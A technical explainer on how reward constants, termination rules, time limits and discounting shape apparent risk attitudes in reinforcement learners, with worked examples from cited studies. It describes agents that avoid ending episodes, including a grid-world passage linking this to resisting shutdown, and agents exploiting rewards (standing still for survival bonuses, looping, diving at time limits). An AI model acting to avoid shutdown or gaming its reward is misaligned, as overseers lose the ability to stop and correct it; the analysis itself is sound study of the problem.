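# How Reward and Termination Rules Make Reinforcement Learners Risk-Seeking or Risk-Averse

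## Rewards, episodes and what counts as a risk attitude

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Standard methods train the agent to earn the most reward on average. This aim favours neither safe bets nor gambles, yet an agent trained this way may gamble in one task and play safe in the next. Much of the difference comes from how the designer assigns reward and what ends the task. Behavioural ecologists study a similar problem in animals that choose between steady and variable sources of food. The problem also arises in AI safety, when researchers ask whether an agent would act to prevent its own shutdown.

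### A rover on a track

Suppose a small rover collects soil samples. It charges its battery at a depot and then drives along a track with three sampling sites, using one unit of charge on each leg. The first site yields six samples, the second yields three, and the last yields one.

At every step the rover is in some state, here its position and its charge. It picks an action, which here means choosing a charger or deciding whether to drive on or stop. It then receives a reward, a single number (here, the number of samples it has just collected), and enters a new state. The usual mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

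An episode is one run of the rover from the depot until it stops, runs out of battery or passes the last site. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the end of an episode as a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward. This matters a lot because it sets the value of everything after the end to exactly zero.

The return is the total reward of the episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

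G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A full drive past all three sites returns 10 samples when γ = 1, and 6 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 9.51 when γ = 0.9. Murphy interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans as though it had about 20 steps left. An agent's horizon is the number of remaining steps in which it can collect reward.

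The value function gives the expected return from a state onward under a given policy. If the rover leaves the depot with two units of charge, the value of that state is 9 under a policy of driving until the battery is flat and 6 under a policy of stopping at the first site. From here on, γ is 1 and the rover always drives until its battery is flat or it runs out of track. The value V(c) of leaving the depot with c units of charge is then 6 for one unit, 9 for two and 10 for three.

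### Certainty equivalents and curved values

Suppose the depot has two chargers. The steady one always delivers two units. The erratic one delivers one unit or three, with equal probability, so it also averages two.

*A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) gives the definitions that ecologists use. A chooser that prefers the fixed option is risk-averse, one that prefers the variable option is risk-prone (risk-seeking, in machine learning), and one with no preference is risk-neutral. The two options have to vary in the same thing, and they should have the same mean. In one experiment that Houston and Rosenström discuss, wolves passed up a guaranteed pellet of dry food for a gamble between a food they liked better and a stone. Accepting this gamble doesn't make the wolves risk-prone, because it doesn't show how they would choose between fixed and variable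 amounts of one food.

Risk attitude can be measured with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser would treat as exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent. A positive premium means risk aversion, which insurers profit from, and a negative premium means risk seeking, which casinos profit from. An experimenter can find the certainty equivalent by varying the sure amount until the chooser is indifferent, without knowing the chooser's inner valuation.

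The shape of the value curve determines the sign of the premium. A concave curve lies above any straight line joining two of its points, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before, while a convex curve lies below such lines. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the values on a concave curve is never more than the value of the average, E[V(x)] ≤ V(E[x]). The inequality reverses for a convex curve.

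On the rover's track the sites get poorer with distance, so V is concave. The steady charger leads to a return of 9 and the erratic one to 6 or 10, which averages 8, so the rover should take the steady charger. If the track is reversed, so that the sites yield one, three and six samples, V becomes convex (1, 4, 10). The steady charger then returns 4 and the erratic one averages 5.5, so the rover should take the erratic one. The table adds a third track on which every site yields three samples. The certainty equivalents in the table assume that a fraction of a unit of charge earns the same fraction of the next site's samples.

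| Samples at the three sites | Return, steady charger | Mean return, erratic charger | Certainty equivalent of the erratic charger (units of charge) | Risk premium (units of charge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 9 | 8 (6 or 10) | 1.67 | +0.33 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 6 (3 or 9) | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4 | 5.5 (1 or 10) | 2.25 | −0.25 |

### Neutral about return, not about charge

In all three rows, the rover maximizes the expected number of samples. On the even track it is indifferent between a sure 6 and a coin-flip between 3 and 9, so the spread of the return doesn't affect its choice. On the other two tracks it turns down a charger only because that charger earns fewer samples on average.

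An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral about return itself, but it can still look risk-averse or risk-seeking about money, energy, position on a board, or anything else that affects how much return it can go on to collect. Calling such an agent "risk-averse" is therefore meaningful only if the quantity is specified.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates risk neutrality about return with a choice between a reliable reward of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. Many people would want a machine to take the 5, but an ordinary reinforcement learner takes the gamble because its expected reward is 5.5.

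"Reward" means different things in foraging research and reinforcement learning. In the foraging literature it usually means food, which corresponds to the rover's charge, not to its samples. The counterpart of the learner's expected return is reproductive value, the animal's expected future contribution to later generations given its present state. Houston and Rosenström point out that maximising expected value and maximising expected reward imply different risk preferences, and the same is true of maximising the rover's expected return and maximising its expected charge.

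### Tastes, tasks and learning errors

People use "risk attitude" for three things that have different causes and different remedies.

One kind of risk attitude is a preference that the designer writes into the objective. With exponential utility, the agent maximises the certainty equivalent (1/λ) log E[e^(λG)] instead of the mean of the return G. A negative λ makes it risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) shows that for normally distributed returns the formula reduces to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. At λ = −0.1, the 50% chance of 11 is worth about 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5. Conditional value at risk instead averages only the worst returns, such as the worst tenth or the worst half. The gamble is worth nothing at either of those settings. *Two steps to risk sensitivity*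 (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) considers conditional value at risk as a model of how people and animals plan.

Skalse and Abate proved that a designer generally cannot get the same effect by adjusting the rewards and leaving the objective alone. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. No choice of step-by-step reward can therefore turn the return into a concave utility.

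Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't take that into account. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Suppose the objective is the mean return minus κ times its variance, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists among the common risk measures. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the random draw always gives a total of exactly 1. The second policy scores higher when κ exceeds 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the draw. Bowling and colleagues note that including the missing history in the state solves the problem.

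Despite the theorem, Skalse and Abate allow that a tailored reward may reproduce a curved utility in a particular environment where only some trajectories can happen. Designing that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and it would not carry over to another. They also show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. A designer can therefore write a reward that makes a robot behave cautiously in a building the designer knows well, but making the robot cautious about return across environments requires a different objective.

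Such objectives have their own drawbacks. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) calls traditional mean-variance formulations inherently limited and conditional value at risk notoriously difficult to optimise over a sequence of decisions. Designers must also choose whether to measure risk over the whole trajectory or afresh at each step, a distinction drawn in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025).

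A risk attitude written into the objective can also be temporary. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use one to train teams of agents. In their example, two players earn 2 if both pick their first action, 6 if both pick their second, and −10 if they differ. If each starts out picking the first action 90% of the time, players who learn one at a time in the ordinary way settle on the first action and earn 2. Under exponential utility with λ above roughly 0.55, the rare 6 counts for enough that both players switch to their second action. Sinha and colleagues then lower λ gradually, so the team finishes training under the ordinary, risk-neutral objective.

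The rover shows the next kind of risk attitude, a response that the task produces. It prefers steady chargers because of the order of the sites, and reversing the order reverses the behaviour. This kind also includes limited liability, where an agent can't lose more than it has because its episode ends when its budget reaches zero, and the energy budget rule, the prediction that a forager prefers variable food when its expected intake won't cover its needs.

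The remaining kind is a by-product of imperfect learning. Suppose a learner on the 1, 3, 6 track tries each charger once and from then on repeats whichever gave the higher return. Half of such learners will get one unit from the erratic charger, for a return of 1 against the steady charger's 4, and will never try it again. They will look risk-averse on a task where the erratic charger has the higher average return. On the 6, 3, 1 track, half will get a return of 10 from the erratic charger against 9 from the steady one, and will look risk-seeking on a task where the steady charger has the higher average return. Both groups choose this way because they have too little data, not because they have a real attitude to risk.

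A taste can be hard to tell from a by-product, because a designer may build the taste into the learning rule. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) applies a utility function to the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got. A concave function gives disappointments more weight than pleasant surprises of the same size, which makes the learner risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues used a related rule to train five agents on one small grid, where each agent had to reach a reward while a strong wind could blow it into water. The agents differed only in the risk parameter, so any systematic difference between their routes would come from the rule. The unequal weighting here is deliberate, so it counts as a taste. If the designers hadn't intended it, it would be a by-product, and more training still wouldn't remove it, because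 the estimates settle on a skewed value.

Two simple interventions help to tell the causes apart. The first is to change the task, for example by reversing the rover's track. If the task produces the response, the response should change in a predictable direction. The second is to offer a gamble in reward itself on the last step of the episode, such as a certain 5 against an even chance of 0 or 10, when the winnings cannot affect anything later. An agent that maximises expected return and has learnt the odds correctly is indifferent between the two options, so a consistent preference points to the objective or the learning rather than the task.

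### Avoiding variance and avoiding the end

Risk aversion is often confused with termination avoidance. A risk-averse agent gives up some average payoff for less variability, while a termination-avoiding agent gives up some immediate reward to lower the chance that the episode ends. Termination here means an end after which the learner counts no further reward. It differs from truncation, an outside cut-off after which the learner still estimates the reward it would have collected if the episode had continued.

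The two tendencies often lead to the same action. A robot that stays away from a cliff edge avoids both a wide spread of outcomes and an early end, so an observer can't tell which tendency explains its behaviour. The tendencies can also favour opposite actions. Suppose the rover is far out on a longer track with its battery almost flat. It can hand in its load now for a reward of 6, which ends the episode. Or it can continue, with an even chance of finding a charging point and going on to collect 12, and an even chance that the battery runs out at once and it collects nothing.

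Both options average 6 samples. A rover whose objective penalizes variance hands in its load, which ends the episode for certain. A rover that will sacrifice reward to keep the episode going continues instead. It gives up six certain samples and accepts all the variance to cut the chance of ending immediately from 100% to 50%.

A maximiser of expected return is indifferent between the two options. If the 12 is raised to 13, it continues, which makes it termination-avoiding by the definition above, though it is still neutral about variation in return. If the 12 is lowered to 11, it ends the episode. Its attitudes to variance and to ending are the same in both cases, and only the reward for continuing has changed. If the expected return from continuing were negative, the rover would do better to end the episode even for no reward.

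## Living costs and survival bonuses

Adding the same amount to the reward of every step can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length, because a longer episode collects the amount more often. A positive amount, called a survival bonus, makes continuing the episode more attractive. Designers of simulated walking robots use one to reward staying upright. A negative amount, called a living cost, makes continuing less attractive and encourages an agent to reach its goal sooner.

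### How a constant changes the best policy

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and has a return of G. If the designer adds c to the reward of each step and there is no discounting, the new return is

G′ = G + cT

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and E[T] the expected length of an episode under that policy. Averaging over episodes gives

J′(π) = J(π) + c·E[T]

If episodes are the same length under every policy, a constant living cost or survival bonus at each step shifts all expected returns equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this holds for fixed-length tasks and for tasks that never end. When lengths differ, a bonus favours policies with longer episodes and a cost favours policies with shorter ones.

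An agent that receives a reward of c per step might choose between a safe route of 20 steps that always wins 10 and a risky route of 6 steps that wins 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 10. The expected returns are 10 + 20c for the safe route and 6 + 6c for the risky one. They are equal when 14c = −4, so the risky route is better when c is below about −0.29.

| Constant added to each step | Expected return, safe route | Expected return, risky route |
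|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| −0.1 | 8 | 5.4 |
| −0.286 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| −1.5 | −20 | −3 |

At c = −0.5, the agent turns down a certain 10 for a gamble that averages 6, which looks risk-seeking if only the wins and losses are counted. With the living cost included, the safe route returns exactly 0, and the risky one returns 7 or −13, with a mean of 3. The agent is still risk-neutral about return and chooses the risky route because it is shorter.

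If the agent can also quit immediately for zero reward, quitting beats both routes when c is below −1. Any positive c gives the agent a reason to delay even a certain win, because each idle step adds reward. Without discounting or a time limit, it could always increase its total reward by waiting longer.

With a discount factor γ, the agent receives c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c from the constant, so the new return is

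G′ = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With discounting, the constant can't add more than c/(1 − γ) however long the episode lasts, which is 100c when γ = 0.99. If both routes give their reward on the last step, the same discount factor moves the switching point in the example from −0.29 to −0.21, because the safe route's reward arrives later and is discounted more. A small bonus may also do no harm. An agent one step away from a certain reward of 10 gains by waiting forever only if c is greater than 10(1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.10 when γ = 0.99.

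### The 4×3 grid world

A well-known example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) works through a version in which a robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns, starting in the top left corner. The bottom right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly above it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row.

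Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A robot that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Entering any ordinary square earns a fixed reward, which corresponds to c. The best policy changes with this reward as follows. Other policies are best in the gaps between the ranges.

| Reward for each ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
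| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from the top row, with a small risk remaining |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of ending at −1 |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

When the penalty for each step is very large, the robot goes along the top row and drops into the −1 exit, which is four moves from the start. The +1 exit is five moves away. The exits differ by 2, so if moves never failed, the robot would prefer the −1 exit only if the penalty per step were more than 2. The actual threshold is lower because moves can fail, so an extra move takes more than one step on average.

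With a moderate living cost, the robot takes the shortest route to the +1 exit. Two routes from the start are equally short, and it picks the one that stays away from the −1 exit. But from the second square of the top row, it goes right and then down past the −1 exit, because that route takes four moves and the route around the other side of the wall takes six.

With a reward of −0.04 per move, the robot turns back at the third square of the top row, but the choice is close. Gao calculates an expected return of 0.651 for going left and 0.632 for going down. The exit is at least seven moves away going left and three going down, so going down becomes better once the living cost exceeds 0.085.

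In the range of step rewards just below zero, the robot is so cautious that, in the corner above the −1 exit, it pushes upwards into the wall until a slip carries it left. This takes ten attempts on average. Trying to go left would get it out in about 1.1 attempts, but with a one-in-nine chance of falling into the −1 exit. Avoiding that risk is worth the nine or so extra steps only while the penalty per step is less than about 0.022, so the range ends there.

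Once the per-step reward is positive, the robot never leaves. On the three squares next to an exit, it chooses moves that can't take it out. Gao concludes that, in general, better conditions make the policy more conservative, but caution about the −1 exit can't explain why the robot also avoids the +1 exit. It is avoiding termination, and the same reasoning would apply to anything else that ended the episode, including a shutdown.

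### Walking robots that stand still

A bonus can also cause trouble without changing which policy is best, as simulated walking shows. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated bodies by randomly changing the numbers that define a policy and moving towards the changes that brought more reward. Several of their tasks gave a survival bonus until the body fell over. The Humanoid task gave 5 per step, and the search found policies that made the humanoid stand still for the full 1,000 steps, receiving 5,000 minus a small penalty for effort.

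Mania and colleagues found humanoid policies that averaged more than 11,500, far more than the 5,000 in bonuses that a humanoid collects by standing still for 1,000 steps. One that walks for 1,000 steps collects the same bonuses plus the reward for moving forward, but walking is hard to reach from standing. If a humanoid earns 300 for forward movement in an early attempt and falls at step 100, it also collects 500 in bonuses, for a total of 800. A search that follows higher returns will therefore move back towards standing.

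Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. They also objected to the scores other researchers had used as signs of success on this task. A motionless humanoid easily passes one of these scores, 2,500, and almost reaches another, 5,280. In *ClipUp*, Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) encountered the same problem with an evolutionary method and also removed the bonus.

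Removing the survival bonus doesn't always help. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, running each setting ten times. They tested the policies without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. Walkers trained with no bonus fell forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced without taking a step. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking.

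Reda and colleagues concluded that a survival bonus was necessary, while Mania and colleagues got better results without one. They used different simulators and very different learning methods. Reda's group used TD3, which trains neural networks and explores by adding random noise to the actions. Mania's group searched over simple policies that add no noise. Mania's group suggested that designers had probably included the bonus to help policies with random actions, whose constant jitter makes it harder to stand still. This could explain the disagreement, but neither group ran the comparison needed to test that explanation.

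Reda and colleagues found that policies were more likely to get stuck standing when they output target joint angles than when they output torques. A single fixed set of angles can hold a body upright, so the learner easily finds a pose that earns the survival bonus. Starting episodes from a wider range of postures helped the walker learn a basic gait first.

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives walking robots much more guidance than a bonus for staying upright. It first uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to follow recordings of human movement. It then distills that policy into a smaller one that responds to a commanded speed and direction, and trains the smaller policy further on a wider range of commands. The method worked on three humanoid robots. A robot that stands still when told to walk does badly at matching the recording and following the command, so this training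 should depend less on the exact size of a survival bonus.

### Imitation rewards with a built-in sign

Designers can also add a survival bonus by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Standard implementations give zero reward after the episode ends, so the first formula rewards survival and the second rewards finishing, regardless of what the expert was trying to do.

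In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how strong this effect is by using an untrained discriminator. It gave D = 0.5 for every action, so the positive formula gave a reward of about 0.69 on every step, which carried no information about the expert. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent still earned about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

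The positive formula backfires when the expert is trying to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The agent can instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the rewarded move before finishing. At γ = 0.99, the direct path is better only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With a fully trained discriminator, the figure is about 63%, so the agent does better by looping. In the same study, agents with the positive formula failed completely at making a robot arm reach or push blocks, even with 600 human demonstrations.

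Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. They considered an ideal discriminator, which gives a fixed reward for expert actions and none for others. They calculated that even then, an agent prefers looping to finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and most practical values are much closer to 1.

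They then tested several rewards on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, for instance, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as a success. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
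|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In the third row, the agent receives only a living cost. This is enough to solve Empty perfectly, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the cost early. It never works on RedBlueDoors, where the agent should open a red door and then a blue one but can end the episode by opening the blue one first.

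The neutral reward can take either sign, and it did best overall. Each figure comes from only 60 episodes, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 on GoToDoor is two or three episodes. The failure of the positive reward is much clearer.

The "neutral" reward may not be entirely neutral. Kostrikov and colleagues had examined the same formula in an earlier imitation method and found that its rewards tend to be negative at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the untrained agent, so the agent learns to end episodes early. This does little harm when the task is to reach a goal quickly, as in all five grid tasks, but is harmful when the agent needs to stay upright.

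The bias can depend on which implementation of an algorithm a researcher uses. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks to detect it. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and stop early in the second. Two implementations of a popular adversarial method matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. A third implementation had the opposite bias.

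### Rewards inferred from preferences

Another way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the answers. The usual model assumes that

P(first clip preferred) = logistic(total reward of first clip − total reward of second clip)

The logistic function turns the difference between the two clips' total rewards into a probability. If both clips last k steps, adding c to every reward adds ck to both totals, and the difference stays the same. The answers therefore contain no information about c, so the fitted reward can include any constant.

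Knox and colleagues describe a grid task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal, yet both reward functions predict the same preferences. In experiments with both simulated and human preferences, the usual model did extremely badly on grid tasks of varying length unless they corrected for this problem. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers who work on learning from preferences often make every episode the same length.

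Knox and colleagues also propose a different model of how people choose, in which they judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. If a constant added to every step's reward changes which actions are best, it also changes the predicted preferences, so the data can rule it out. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited data this model recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies. The proof assumes that people choose as the model describes, but they found that it predicted human choices better than the usual model.

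Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret but the program assumes the usual model, the program learns an estimate of each action's advantage. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the rest. Using the exact advantage as a reward would still lead to the right policy, but small errors can push the estimate for the best action above or below zero, and those errors act like small bonuses or costs.

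If an undiscounted agent can find a path that returns to its starting state with a positive total reward, it will repeat that loop forever. If every loop loses reward, it will look for a way to end the episode. Knox and colleagues used this rule to predict when treating the estimate as a reward would do better or worse than choosing the action with the highest estimate. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, and the rule correctly predicted which did better in 73 of those.

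The problem does not arise for many language models trained on human preferences, because their developers treat each response as a complete one-step episode, so the constant adds the same amount to every response. Knox and colleagues describe this practice and criticise it for other reasons. The constant could matter again if rewards were added up over conversations of varying length.

### Removing an unwanted constant

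The constant causes trouble because it stops when the episode ends. One remedy is to let it carry on. Kostrikov and colleagues did this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the terminal state, also called an absorbing state, instead of fixing it at zero. If the learned reward there is r_end, the last step is worth

(reward for the last step) + γ·r_end/(1 − γ)

Suppose the discriminator adds an unwanted constant c to every reward, including r_end. An episode of T steps collects c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) from the constant while it runs and γᵀc/(1 − γ) afterwards. The sum is c/(1 − γ) for any T, so the constant no longer favours long or short episodes. With the absorbing-state reward and a different learning algorithm, the robot arm quickly learned the tasks it had failed to learn with the positive formula. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the agent learned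 the value of the absorbing state step by step than when they calculated it directly.

Their method represents every ending with the same absorbing state, so it can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. Jena and colleagues found that it succeeded in every episode on the Empty task but in only 26% on GoToDoor, where opening the wrong door leads to the same absorbing state as opening the right one. They tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may account for part of the drop.

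A similar idea helps when rewards are learned from preferences between clips. Suppose one three-step clip ends after its first step and the other runs for all three. If the two steps after the end count as exactly zero, adding c to each of the other rewards raises one total by c and the other by 3c, so a preference between the clips gives information about c. Knox and colleagues found that including such clips moved the best action's value closer to zero but didn't remove the bias entirely. They warn that learned rewards still often carry an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid termination.

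Potential-based shaping lets a designer add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel out. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the resulting return for an episode of n steps as

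G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All policies start in the same state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect their ranking, but the potential of the final state does because policies may end in different places and at different times. The solution, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

For example, let the potential be minus the distance to a goal, with no discounting. Shaping then gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away, so walking in circles adds nothing to the return. Suppose the agent starts 20 steps away and can also end the episode by failing. If it fails 2 steps from the goal and that state keeps its potential of −2, shaping adds 18 to its return, but adds nothing if it fails at the start. If every ending has zero potential, shaping adds 20 whether the agent fails near the goal, fails at the start or succeeds.

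The same formula shows how to neutralise a survival bonus of c per step. If every state before the end has a potential of −c/(1 − γ), each ordinary step earns c and the last step earns c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the bonus forever. For a humanoid earning 5 per step with γ = 0.99, the reward for falling over would have to be 500. The bonus would then no longer discourage falling, so a designer who wants the robot to stay upright shouldn't neutralise it. Likewise, a living cost belongs in the reward when finishing sooner is actually better.

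If only the goal earns reward, setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also discards information about how close the agent came, because every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return. Cipollone and colleagues wanted to keep that information to speed up exploration, so they let final states keep their potentials and trained two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions during training. The other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy, so the bias from the final potentials affects where the agent explores but not the policy it eventually converges to.

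## Time limits, discounting and behaviour that ends the episode

A constant added to the reward at each step favours long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative, because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. All other reward stops then too, so the agent's behaviour near the end depends on the value the learning algorithm assigns to what would have followed, and on whether the agent can influence when the episode ends.

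### What the last step is worth

Many methods learn the value function one step at a time. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the learner moves its estimate for s towards a target of r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of everything after it. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate helps to improve another. On the last step, the target depends on why the episode ended:

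Terminated: target = r

Truncated: target = r + γV(s′)

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per step by driving normally, or 3 on one step by driving so hard that its motor burns out. With γ = 0.9, a working robot has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and a burnt-out one has a value of 0. If the last step before the time limit counts as a termination, the target is 3 for burning out the motor and 1 for driving normally. A robot that can tell when the limit is near will therefore learn to burn out its motor on that step. If the step counts as a truncation, the targets are 3 and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the robot learns to drive normally.

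*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from racing. Gymnasium is a widely used library of training tasks that, unlike its predecessor OpenAI Gym, clearly separates the signals for termination and truncation. If finishing the last lap is a termination, the agent loses no reward if the car crashes just past the line. If it is a truncation, the agent drives as though the race continued, which is slower over the laps that count but safer at the end. The right signal depends on whether the designer cares what happens after the finish.

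Recent software builds in the same distinction. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) provides fast code for seven standard reinforcement learning calculations. Those that use the value of the next state set it to zero after a termination and use a continuation value after a truncation. The user has to supply the continuation value separately because training data often stores episodes back to back. The state recorded after a truncated step is then the first state of a new episode, not the one the agent had reached.

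Mistaking a truncation for a failure can also distort evaluation. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) is about how to score a robot's policy from recorded attempts. Some attempts run out of time while the robot is still making progress, and assuming they would never have succeeded makes the policy look worse than it is.

### Agents that cannot see the clock

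Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) drew attention to these errors in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, when popular benchmarks still presented time limits as terminations. One of their tests used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and one worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of −1, and staying put gave 0. Episodes started in a random square and lasted at most three steps. Three versions of the same learner learned different policies.

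| Can the agent see the time left? | Treatment of the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No | Termination | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Yes | Termination | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| No | Truncation | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

The first agent wastes moves because it averages over situations that it can't tell apart. A square next to the larger goal has a value of 49. In squares further away, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, so a third of its updates come at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues give the learned value as

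v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γv(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

where s′ is the best neighbouring square. At γ = 0.99, this comes to about 31 for a square two moves from the goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But an agent four moves away can't arrive in three steps, and trying costs it about 3. Its behaviour looks like a taste for long shots, but the cause is that its input leaves out the time.

A visible clock can also change how much risk an agent should take. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from an exit that pays 1. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a crash, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. The calculations here assume that the car otherwise stays where it is. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better, at 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, the car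 can wait first and overtake only if it has to, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking straight away succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best policy is therefore to wait and overtake only at the last moment, even though the agent is risk-neutral about return. The agent that could see the clock learned to adapt in this way. Agents without it settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed between training runs.

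Pardo and colleagues also trained simulated robots on 19 control tasks with PPO, a common method that adjusts a neural-network policy in small steps. Adding the remaining time to the input improved performance on several tasks. The benefit was greatest without discounting, where the agent that lacked this input often failed badly. On a one-legged hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended.

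That dive is the right move if only the distance covered in 300 steps matters, but it's a fall if the robot is supposed to keep going. When the learner treated the time limit as a truncation, a hopper trained on episodes of a few hundred steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Reda and colleagues later made the same change with a different learning method and also got better results, especially for two robots that often reach the time limit.

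### Discounting as a chance of ending

Murphy interprets the discount factor as a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, which is exact for an agent that maximises expected return. If rewards are undiscounted but the episode continues with probability γ after each step, whatever the agent does, the agent receives the reward at step t with probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward therefore equals the expected discounted return, even if the rewards are random. An agent that maximises expected return will choose the same policy whether the designer sets γ to 0.9 or ends the episode with probability 0.1 after each step.

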